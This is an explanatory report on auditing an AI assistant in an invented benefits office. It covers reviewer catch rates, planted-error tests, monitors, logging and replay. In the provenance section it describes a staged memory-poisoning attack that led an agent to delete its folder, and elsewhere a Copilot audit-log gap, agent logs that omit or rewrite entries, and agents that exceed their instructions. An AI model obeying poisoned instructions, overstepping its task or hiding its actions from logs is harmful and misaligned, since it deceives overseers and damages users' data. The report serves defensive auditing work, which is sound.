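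Deletion can also destroy evidence. If a claimant appeals in December, the office will need to show that the overtime note influenced the August decision. That note contains no personal data, so the office can archive it after revoking it. A note about a claimant's illness is harder to justify keeping. EU data protection law allows exceptions to deletion, for example when an organisation needs the data for a legal claim, but that doesn't justify keeping every note in case it becomes useful. Once the office no longer has a reason to keep the illness note, it can delete the text and retain the note's identifier, the date and the name of the person who deleted it.

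Saleh and colleagues also tested a way to stop deleted information from coming back. The system keeps a coded fingerprint of the deleted value and blocks any new entry with that exact value. The fingerprint doesn't catch rewordings or remove existing copies, and it may still count as personal data if the office can link it to the claimant. The assistant must also have no access to any archive, so the auditor should run the 20 overtime claims again after the office moves the revoked notes there.

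## How can an auditor tell whether human review works?

Outdated documents, expired rules in memory and misused tools can all lead to a wrong draft. The fictional benefits office relies on its caseworkers to catch wrong drafts before letters go out, but an auditor can't tell from the approval log how often they succeed.

Suppose 5% of the week's 1,000 drafts are wrong. If caseworkers catch 60% of those 50 drafts, 20 wrong letters still go out with recorded approval. If they catch only 10%, 45 go out, and the log looks much the same. An auditor therefore has to measure the catch rate.

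### What effective oversight means

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a reviewer who follows the procedure perfectly but does neither is not effective. Their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for research seminars, attended by researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields. When the reviewer's job is to spot bad outputs, oversight can be effective only if the errors are detectable, the reviewer can identify them, and the available interventions work.

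Any one of these can fail while the others hold. Caseworkers could not detect the old earnings limit, for example, because they saw the same outdated page that the assistant used. A caseworker may also have the right payslip but not know how the rules treat seasonal work. Or she may reject the draft after a tool has already sent the letter. An auditor who finds a low catch rate still has to find the cause, because training would help with the seasonal-work rules but not with the outdated page or the early letter.

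An auditor has reason to check whether reviewers can see the steps behind a draft as well as the finished text, because those steps often contain evidence against an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the task failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The typical error entered about a fifth of the way through the run. The study didn't test whether human reviewers could have caught the errors in time.

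### Green's objection

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can give false assurance. He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot do the oversight the policies require. An agency may adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes, and when mistakes get through, the agency and its vendor can blame that person. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should show that it is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then submit both claims to public review.

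The benefits office could easily fit this description. The city accepts an assistant that gets 5% of drafts wrong because a caseworker approves each one, but nobody measures how many errors the caseworkers catch. When a family wrongly loses its housing support, the log lists the caseworker who approved the draft.

Gaube and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, but they argue that an organisation can design the conditions for good oversight and test them. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues instead that people don't need to approve every action, but somebody must decide what the system should do, answer for the results and be able to stop it. Simply removing the reviewers would not help, since even a 60% catch rate stops 30 wrong letters a week.

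Green's objection is convincing when an office treats its approval step as proof of safety, but much weaker when the office has measured what its reviewers catch. He calls for that kind of evidence in his own proposal.

### What happens when people and AI work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them improved performance where people outperformed the AI and reduced it where the AI outperformed people.

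*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear, seems to find the opposite. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, human-AI combinations beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. The two findings are compatible because they use different comparisons. Suppose caseworkers alone decide 85% of claims correctly, the assistant's unreviewed drafts are 95% correct, and the two together reach 92%. An auditor needs all three figures to see that the combination beats the caseworkers alone, even though the caseworkers are turning more right drafts into wrong ones than the reverse.

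A Swedish trial of breast screening shows that a well-tested combination of AI and human review can help. Gommers and colleagues reported its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In AI-supported screening, AI scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, and a second radiologist read only the high-risk scans. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% with standard screening, with no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

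This is strong evidence because the researchers compared two complete arrangements and then followed the women long enough to learn about cancers the radiologists had missed. It doesn't show that adding a reviewer helps every AI system. The benefits office could copy the design by randomly assigning claims to two ways of reviewing drafts, then having experienced staff decide a sample of claims from each group again.

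### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias can cause a caseworker to accept a wrong draft even though the payslip contradicts it, or to overlook a problem because the assistant gave no warning. *Approval fatigue* is a related problem in which people who see too many requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

Some of the best data on approval fatigue come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of Claude's proposed plans, so they were willing to disagree with it, though people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

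Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%). The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a separate model judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the automated check missed.

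Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers protecting their own files. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to what caseworkers would catch. The decline over a session is more useful to an auditor, because a test held only at the start of the day could make reviewers look better than they are.

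Review can also weaken because there is too much to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If those shares cover the same periods as the pull request counts, then for every 100 changes the company used to make, the number without human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

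The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. That is reassuring about obvious faults, but He and colleagues call such measures coarse, and developers don't reverse a change because of an error they haven't noticed. The automated reviewers may have caught as much as the people they replaced, or more, but the company can't tell because it has no catch rate for either.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked how much reviewers wrote in a separate sample of pull requests. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Part of the drop may be due to better code, which would need fewer comments, rather than less careful reading.

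### The shortcuts reviewers take

An auditor also needs to know what reviewers look at. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits for their agents beforehand, planned the work with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched them work. Many gave their agents small tasks, which may explain why watching seemed unnecessary.

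When developers reviewed an agent's work, they often used substitutes for reading the code. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others relied on passing tests or skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd. Some trusted the agent when the subject was unfamiliar. One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. Another felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers. One participant, however, said he read and approved every line.

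Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same technology company as the researchers, and the study didn't count the errors participants missed. The study still suggests good questions for a walkthrough. In the benefits office, the auditor could watch a caseworker review a draft and note whether she opens the payslip or reads only the assistant's summary of it. If she reads only the summary, the auditor should test whether it is enough to reveal the errors that matter. If it is, relying on it is a reasonable way to save time.

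### Five conditions to check

Before measuring the catch rate, an auditor can check whether good review is possible. The table adapts indicators from Ghanem and conditions from Gaube and colleagues, but its warning signs are invented.

| Condition | Indicator | Warning sign in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Errors the caseworker finds in a set of test claims without the assistant's help | She finds nine out of ten on ordinary wages but three out of ten on seasonal work |
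| Time | Review time compared with the time a careful check takes | Half of the approvals take under 40 seconds, but a careful check takes five minutes |
| Information | Share of sampled drafts for which the screen showed the sources and their dates | Payslips open in another program that few caseworkers use |
| Authority | Result of a trial rejection, including how quickly it stops the letter | Approval takes one click, but rejection needs a manager's permission |
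| Vigilance | Catch rate at different times and after different numbers of drafts | Caseworkers catch 70% of planted errors on Monday morning and 40% on Friday afternoon |

These conditions affect each other, since even competent reviewers need time to use their competence. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about approaches such as concentrating on borderline grades, though the workshops didn't measure whether these caught more errors.

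Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that review can be a mere formality when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. They warn that months of good results can increase people's reliance on a system faster than the evidence justifies. They suggest having reviewers explain important decisions in their own words. The benefits office could require a one-sentence explanation for every decision that ends a payment, and the auditor could check whether these explanations refer to the facts of each claim or repeat the same phrase.

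Ghanem goes further and wants reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Doing this for all 1,000 drafts would remove most of the benefit of the assistant, but the office could do it for 50 randomly chosen claims a week, which would also keep caseworkers in practice. If deciding a claim from scratch takes 20 minutes, the 50 claims would take about 17 hours, or 25 minutes for each caseworker.

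### What the override rate can show

The override rate is the share of all outputs that reviewers reject or change, and an office can usually calculate it from its log. It sets an upper limit on the catch rate, because a caseworker can't correct a wrong draft without overriding it:

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

Suppose caseworkers review 1,000 drafts a week, 5% of the drafts are wrong, and the caseworkers override 1%. They make ten overrides and there are 50 wrong drafts, so they catch at most 20% of the wrong drafts, even if every override fixes a real error. If four of the overrides only change the wording of correct drafts, the catch rate is 6 out of 50, or 12%.

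A high override rate doesn't show that review works. If caseworkers override 10% of drafts, the formula gives a limit of 200%, which is uninformative because it exceeds 100%. The caseworkers may be correcting every error or rewriting correct letters in their preferred style. The limit is also uninformative for Anthropic's 3% rejection rate unless more than 3% of the requests were dangerous.

The auditor needs an error rate that doesn't depend on what the reviewers noticed. One way to get it is to have experienced staff decide a random sample of approved drafts again, without seeing the first decision. Suppose caseworkers overrode 40 drafts in a week, 30 of them correctly, and approved the other 960. If the staff find four errors in a sample of 200 approved drafts, that implies about 19 errors in all 960. The caseworkers therefore caught 30 of roughly 49 errors, or about 61%.

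That estimate is imprecise because it depends on only four errors. The true share of approved drafts that are wrong could plausibly be between 0.8% and 5%, which puts the catch rate between about 38% and 80%. The auditor could get a better estimate by checking thousands more drafts, but planting errors takes less work.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

If caseworkers catch 60 of 100 planted errors in a seeded-fault test, the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 50% to 69%. With 50 wrong drafts a week, roughly 15 to 25 wrong letters would get through.

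The interval covers only the luck of the draw. The result can still be misleading if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Suppose senior staff invent the errors, and caseworkers miss 40% of them. The auditor then builds a second set from mistakes the assistant really made, and caseworkers miss 60%. Ghanem measures this difference with a ratio:

miss rate on the machine's own errors ÷ miss rate on independently planted errors

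Here the ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the assistant's own errors were no harder to catch. Multiplying the 5% error rate by the 40% miss rate gives an expected 2% of drafts going out wrong, but the actual figure is 3%, which is 30 letters a week instead of 20. The difference arises because the claims the assistant gets wrong also tend to confuse the caseworkers. Ghanem expects this overlap to be larger when reviewers see the machine's answer before forming their own, but has not tested this.

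The auditor should therefore include plenty of the assistant's real mistakes among the planted errors, and spread the errors out over time. Planting 100 errors in a single week would raise the share of wrong drafts from 5% to almost 14%, and caseworkers who kept finding mistakes would probably start looking harder. Over a quarter with 13,000 real drafts, the same 100 errors would raise the share to only 5.7%.

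### Why false alarms count

A caseworker who rejects every draft catches every error, so the test must also include drafts that experienced staff have confirmed are correct. The auditor can then measure how often reviewers reject or wrongly change those drafts.

Suppose caseworkers reject 60% of wrong drafts but also 10% of correct ones. In a normal week with 50 wrong drafts and 950 correct ones, they reject 30 wrong drafts and 95 correct ones. Fewer than a quarter of their rejections are justified, and 95 people wait longer for a decision or receive a worse one.

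Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell good from bad from how cautious they are. A common measure of the ability to tell them apart is:

*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A catch rate of 60% with 10% false alarms gives a *d*′ of 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. Another team might catch 80% of errors but reject 25% of correct drafts, which also gives about 1.5. The two teams recognise errors about equally well, but the second rejects drafts more readily. Telling the first team to be stricter would give it much the same results as the second, with more delays. To improve *d*′, the office would have to give caseworkers something that helps them tell correct drafts from incorrect ones, such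 as dates on the source documents.

Automated reviewers face the same trade-off between false alarms and misses. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reports testing its check for Claude Code on 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. A fast first filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding a slower second stage cut the false alarms from 850 to 40, or 0.4%, but raised the misses to 17%.

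### Keeping planted errors away from claimants

If caseworkers miss a planted error, a real family could lose its housing support. The office can't rely on caseworkers to catch it, because the test is meant to find out whether they do. Anthropic's experiment avoided this problem by changing only the text on the tester's screen, so no dangerous command could run.

The benefits office can do something similar with made-up claimants whose addresses and bank accounts belong to no one. The tools that send letters and change payments should check every claim against a list of planted ones and do nothing if it matches. Caseworkers and the assistant must not be able to read this list. Before the test starts, the auditor approves one planted draft and confirms that no letter leaves and no payment changes. At the end of each day, somebody accounts for every planted draft. If one is missing, the office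 stops sending letters until it is found. The office also has to remove any notes the assistant made about these claimants, or the planted error may reappear in a real draft.

The office should tell caseworkers that it plants errors, though not when, and explain how it will use the results. Punishing individuals would be bad for morale and unfair, because with 100 planted errors among 40 caseworkers, each sees only two or three. A caseworker who normally catches 60% of errors has a 16% chance of missing both if they see two, so several good reviewers could look incompetent through bad luck. It would be better to use the results to promptly show caseworkers what they missed.

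Testing also takes reviewers' time away from real claimants. Reviewing 100 planted errors and 100 correct controls at five minutes each takes about 17 hours. That is easy to justify over a quarter, but harder if the office repeats the test every week without changing anything in response.

### Reviewing everything or concentrating on the risky cases

An office with limited time can give every draft the same short check or spend more time on those most likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much review different AI systems need to reach the same standard. The researchers gave 16 systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave a confidence level with its answer, and a person reviewed answers whose confidence fell below a threshold. The researchers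 set the threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate by themselves, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To show with statistical confidence that at least 76% of final answers would be right, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. The reason is that Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. The expected reliability is:

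(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

For Sonnet 5, this comes to (0.704 × 0.84) + (0.296 × 0.90), or about 86%. For GPT-5.4, it is (0.608 × 0.78) + (0.392 × 0.90), or about 83%. Both are well above 76% because the researchers left a margin for uncertainty.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the cases right, but no people reviewed them. They calculated the lowest reviewer success rate at which each arrangement would still meet the target, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. If real reviewers got 75% right, only the arrangement with Sonnet 5 would meet the target. An auditor can use this kind of minimum as the pass mark for a test with real reviewers.

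Suppose a risk rule in the benefits office flags 300 of the 1,000 drafts, and caseworkers catch 30% of errors in a two-minute check, 60% in a five-minute check and 90% in a 12-minute check. These rates are invented, and a real office would have to measure them.

| Arrangement | Staff time per week | Wrong letters if the flagged drafts contain 40 of the 50 errors | Wrong letters if they contain 25 |
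|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes on every draft | 83 hours | 20 | 20 |
| 12 minutes on flagged drafts, no check on the rest | 60 hours | 14 | About 28 |
| 12 minutes on flagged drafts, two minutes on the rest | 83 hours | 11 | 20 |

Which arrangement works best depends on how well the rule finds the errors. If it flags 80% of them, both risk-based arrangements beat the equal check. If it flags only half, the mixed arrangement is no better than the equal check, and leaving unflagged drafts unchecked is clearly worse.

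The assistant's own confidence would be a poor rule by itself for flagging drafts. A draft based on last year's earnings limit may come with high confidence because the assistant found a document that clearly supports it. The office should also flag unusual incomes, large changes in payment and decisions that end someone's support. To find errors the rule misses, experienced staff should fully check a random sample of the unflagged drafts. At 35 a week, they would check 455 in a quarter. If seven of those are wrong, then probably between about 5 and 22 of the 700 unflagged drafts each week are wrong before review.

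Ghanem hypothesizes that when the volume is high, checking a sample of actions afterwards will catch more errors than approving every action, but he leaves this for others to test. He would allow sampling mainly for actions that are limited and easy to reverse. For example, the office could let the assistant correct the spelling of street names and check a sample the next day. If a letter ends housing support, however, the claimant may act on it before anyone finds a mistake. The mixed arrangement is better for these letters because a caseworker still sees every draft before it goes out. In the Swedish trial, too, at least one radiologist read every scan.

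## Can the records show what the system did?

Suppose the fictional benefits office sends a woman a letter ending her housing support, and she appeals. The approval log shows which caseworker approved the draft and when. To judge the appeal, the office also needs to know which payslip the assistant read, which earnings rule it applied and whether it changed anything in her file.

In 2021, Cobbe and co-authors proposed *reviewability* as a goal for systems like this. Verma and colleagues describe it as rigorous technical and organisational documentation, together with logs that give context about the system and its use. The office has to decide what to record before anyone appeals, because it can't recover most of this information afterwards.

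### What a useful trace holds

| Part of the trace | What to record | What the appeal might depend on |
|---|---|---|
| User and account | The caseworker, the credential and the open claim | Whether the caseworker had the right to open the file |
| Versions | The model, the system prompt and the settings | Whether a later test uses the same system |
| Documents | Each retrieved passage, with its source and date | Whether the draft used last year's earnings limit |
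| Memory | Notes the assistant read and notes it wrote | Whether an expired rule affected the decision |
| Tool calls | The tool, the values sent to it and the result | Whether the assistant changed the claimant's income |
| Approval | Who approved which exact text, and when | Whether the letter matches the approved draft |
| Final effects | Delivery of the letter and any change in payment | What happened to the claimant |

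Commercial products record much of this. According to Microsoft, its audit records for Copilot include the user, the time, the files Copilot opened and the versions of the agent and model. The records identify each prompt and reply but don't include the text, so an auditor needs another record for that. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, treats a log without a usable link to the system's version as a separate fault, because nobody can use such a log to reproduce a decision.

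### Which input led to which action?

An ordinary event log lists events in order. It might show that the assistant opened a claimant's letter at 10:02:11 and changed the claimant's bank details at 10:02:15, but not whether the new account number came from the letter, the caseworker's request or a saved note. To find that out, the auditor needs a record of where the assistant got each value it sent to a tool.

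*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a *provenance graph*. Its nodes are pieces of content, such as documents and notes, and steps, such as searches and tool calls. Labelled arrows connect the nodes. The graph shows where information went during one task, whereas the map of the system shows where it can go. The labels also distinguish information that influenced a decision from information that justified it. For example, a false note may cause the assistant to stop a payment without being a good reason to stop it.

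Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, used such a graph to explain a deletion. They staged the attack in OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, with GPT-5 as the model. The attacker presented a command that deletes the agent's working folder as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it in long-term memory. In a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and ran the command. An ordinary log would show the deletion, but the user might have asked for it. The audit had four steps:

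1. **Find a starting point.** The audit began at the tool call that contained the deletion command.
2. **Trace backwards.** The same command appeared in a memory entry that the agent had retrieved. The record of how the agent wrote that entry led back to text from outside, which the agent had treated as a user preference.
3. **Trace forwards.** The tool's result confirmed that the folder was gone.
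4. **Judge the path.** Untrusted text had shaped the command, and the damage went beyond the user's task, so the audit classified the event as tool misuse that began with memory poisoning.

The identical wording made this path fairly easy to follow. Li and colleagues tested four attack scenarios they set up themselves, and they give no rate for missed attacks or false alarms. They also assume nobody tampers with the recording software. If the benefits office didn't record when the assistant writes notes, an auditor could trace a bad change back to a note but not to the letter behind it.

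Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found that few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as checking claims, blocking unsafe actions and auditing. None of the 25 entries in their benchmark catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence to final effects and repair. The descriptions of the tracing systems also contain little about protecting traces from alteration. The review started from 15 chosen papers and followed citations, so it could have missed better systems, especially commercial ones.

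The review also found no agreed measure of how complete a trace is. Missing events are hard to count because the trace has no record of them.

### Forty changes without an explanation

An auditor can get around that problem when a separate system records the same events. Suppose the assistant's log shows 5,000 changes to claimants' records in a quarter, while the case database shows 5,040 changes made with the assistant's credential. At least 40 changes, or 0.8% of the database's total, need explaining.

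The auditor then matches the entries one by one and finds 4,985 that appear in both records. Another 55 changes appear only in the database, and 15 appear only in the log. The totals differed by only 40 because the two kinds of error partly cancelled out.

Suppose 30 of the 55 changes missing from the log are repeats, which the tool sent because the database responded slowly. The log recorded only one attempt each time. A script that somebody had set up with the assistant's credential made another 18. The remaining seven have no explanation, so the auditor should look at those claims first. The 15 entries that appear only in the log are address corrections that it recorded as successful but the database had rejected, so letters kept going to the old addresses.

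*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) requires this two-way matching before an auditor accepts a claim that an agent logs every external action. The other record must be one that the agent does not write and that no relevant action can bypass. A copy of the agent's log would be useless because it would omit any change that the log omits. An attacker who controlled the assistant could also delete entries from any log that the assistant can edit. The auditor should therefore try to alter the database's change history using the assistant's credential, and check that the database rejects the attempt.

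Zhao applies the same approach to approvals at an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. Its policy requires an approval on the authorisation server for each email with an attachment. The auditor compares the agent's log with the server's record and the mail gateway's deliveries. For one email, all three records match. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server has no matching approval, which is enough to contradict the claim. For a third, the firm has lost an hour of the server's log, so Zhao classes the result as undecidable. The benefits office should report such cases separately, since if they counted as passes, the office could improve its results by losing records.

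No case database records what passes between the assistant and its model. *Hearsay* (2026) uses a separate program to record every request to the model and every reply. The auditor's software then compares this record with the agent's own log to find entries that the agent's software left out, invented or rewrote.

### The files that Copilot opened without an audit entry

Reads are harder to check than changes because opening a file doesn't change its contents. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log showing that Copilot had opened it. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he could make this happen by asking Copilot not to link to the file. The log normally records Copilot's reads in a Copilot entry instead of the usual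 file-access entry, so customers could not rely on a second entry to reveal the omission.

Korman reported the flaw at once, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", scheduled a full fix for 17 August and allowed him to publish the next day. It told him it had no plans to disclose the flaw to customers and would not issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw. Its first reason was that customers didn't need to do anything. According to heise online's article *AI assistant*, however, Microsoft had promised about a year earlier to issue these numbers for critical cloud flaws even when customers didn't need to act. Microsoft then said this flaw was not "critical". Korman accepts that the decision follows Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy.

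Korman has a strong case that customers should be told about the flaw. The fix corrects new entries, but a customer who never hears about the flaw may treat a missing entry from July as proof that nobody opened a file. The gap may also have lasted much longer than a few weeks. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed it a year earlier.

Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a retest with a similar request, in which the audit record did list the files. But logging that passes one retest can still fail later. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports a test of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. The researchers created an agent, carried out actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, and waited 24 hours. Four types of action left no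 entry, including removing an agent's sign-in requirement and switching off its conversation logging. Microsoft fixed all four by early October 2025. In November, two were no longer logged consistently, and in March 2026 Microsoft's engineers replied that they could not reproduce the problem.

The benefits office can test its own log in the same way. The auditor carries out 50 known actions, including opening a marked file and switching off a logging setting, and looks for each one in the log. The office should repeat the test after software updates.

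### Has anyone altered the log?

*Integrity* means that nobody has altered the recorded entries. Many systems protect it with a *hash chain*. Each entry's hash, or fingerprint, also depends on the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, entryₙ)

Here *H* is the hash function and *n* is the entry's number. If somebody edits entry 300, its stored hash no longer matches its contents. Recalculating that hash breaks the link to entry 301, so they would also have to recalculate every later hash in the log.

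The hash chain cannot reveal an event that the system never recorded. It also gives little protection against someone who can rewrite the whole log, because they can recalculate every hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' permissions, recommends storing the latest hash in an outside record that nobody can overwrite. If the benefits office sent this hash to the city's auditors every night, a later rewrite of August's entries would no longer match the auditors' copy. Someone could still rewrite that day's entries before the hash was sent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator when there is no outside copy.

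The auditor tests the log's integrity check by editing one entry and deleting another in a copy of the log. The check should report both changes. The auditor then deletes the last ten entries from a fresh copy. The shorter chain is still valid, so the deletion can be detected only by comparing the chain with the hash stored outside the log.

### Explanations and replay

Even a complete and unaltered log may not show what caused a decision. The assistant can offer an explanation, but the model generates that text the same way it generates the letter. Wang and colleagues note that a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions, and they class such self-reports as the weakest links in a trace. The software can directly record that the assistant retrieved a payslip, but someone has to test whether the payslip changed the draft. Even a careful reader can give the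 assistant's account too much weight. *Hearsay* found that most of what examiners cited from its independent record was the agent's own words, which proved only that the agent had produced them.

More detailed logging doesn't solve this problem. Wang and colleagues recommend recording each step, then spending the remaining effort on replay and on people who judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

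In a *replay*, the auditor runs a past task again. An exact repeat often fails because the supplier has replaced the model, the document index has changed or the claimant's record now contains new information. Even with the same version and input, the model may give a different answer. Saving the original documents and tool results removes some of these differences. But if the assistant calls a different tool during the replay, the trace has no saved result for that call.

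Replay can still help establish a cause if the auditor changes one thing and compares the results, as in the test of the expired overtime rule. For this appeal, the auditor could replay the woman's claim 20 times with a certain note in the assistant's memory and 20 times without it. The replays must run in a test copy of the system so that they don't send another letter or change a payment.

If the assistant used 20 documents and five notes, testing each of them 20 times would take 500 runs. The office could do that for one serious appeal, but not for all 1,000 drafts a week.

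Replay also depends on assumptions about the parts the auditor didn't change. USC's *The Auditable AI Ecosystem* describes research on using existing logs to assess the risk of changing an agent. The replay method in that research assumes that the other components behave as before and that the agent doesn't anticipate the change. The first assumption would fail if, for example, the supplier updated its filters between two sets of runs.

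### How much should the office keep?

A full trace would copy some of the office's most sensitive material, such as payslips and doctors' reports, into the log, and anyone with access to the log could read it without opening the claim files. Detailed records can also create legal work. Office 365 IT Pros cite a law firm's concern that if the records show which files Copilot opened, the other side in a lawsuit may demand those files.

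Some organisations limit what they store. *ENCO* (2024) describes a platform for company assistants that let each team choose whether to store full conversations. The platform also removed the links to users. This protects employees, but an auditor could not use those conversations to find out whose request caused a particular action.

The volume of text is another problem. Logs from computer-use tests in *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) averaged 16,800 tokens (word fragments), of which 14,000 to 15,000 were file contents and command outputs. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 1,000 such logs would contain over 12 million words. Condensed records take less work to check, but they lose evidence. When models checked the logs for policy violations, two kinds of condensed record scored 0.743 and 0.770, compared with 0.896 for the full log. Adding back every action that changed something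 raised the lower score to 0.855. In a separate test, condensed records often left out whether the user or the agent had acted, which caused most of the false alarms on one policy. The benefits office should therefore keep a full record of every change and who made it, even if it shortens the rest.

Storage periods can also be too short. Microsoft keeps logs of other companies' AI applications for 180 days, which is at least a day short of the six-month minimum in the AI Act. The office would have to export those logs to keep them longer.

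*aiAuthZ* describes a way to erase private text without breaking the hash chain. The system encrypts the text and calculates each entry's hash from a fingerprint of it. After the retention period, it erases the encrypted text but keeps the fingerprint, the decision and the entry's place in the chain. The benefits office could do this once the time for an appeal has passed. It could still prove that a caseworker approved the decision on 14 August, but could no longer show the payslip it was based on.

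## Do the organisation's rules work in practice?

A log can show that the fictional benefits assistant gained access to a new folder on a Friday afternoon, but not whether the person who granted that access was allowed to. To judge that, an auditor has to look at the organisation's rules on who owns the system, who may change or stop it, and how the office buys software, trains staff, answers complaints and handles incidents.

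Most offices can produce a document on each of these subjects, and the auditor can use it to test the design of the rules. To test whether the rules work in practice, the auditor has to find records of what people did, or set up a situation and time their response.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

In May 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's national audit office, published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*. According to the report, the government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors had written one in 2021 in consultation with many government organisations. They chose nine algorithms that government bodies were using in different areas, looking for those with a large effect on people and businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use.

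The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that three of the nine met every requirement. One matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations, one checks benefit payments, and one decides whether drivers are medically fit. The last makes some decisions automatically, so automation alone didn't cause an algorithm to fail.

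Many of the failures in the other six were organisational. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that assesses passport photographs, and could not itself verify that the algorithm worked correctly. Neither it nor the migration directorate had agreed with its supplier who was responsible for what. The police did not check their crime forecasting system for bias. Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. The department that awards housing benefits, the closest real counterpart to the invented office, was at risk because its general controls were inadequate.

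The audit shows that serious gaps can remain in systems that assess passport photographs, state pension applications and housing benefits. Because the auditors looked for risky algorithms, six out of nine is not an estimate of the failure rate across the Dutch government.

The minister responsible for digital policy promised immediate action, but the Netherlands Court of Audit found the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying because they seemed to conflict with that promise. The auditors have since revised their requirements. Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025) describe the 2024 version in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*. It covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, general controls and ethics. They find it very detailed but criticise it for not covering human rights in general.

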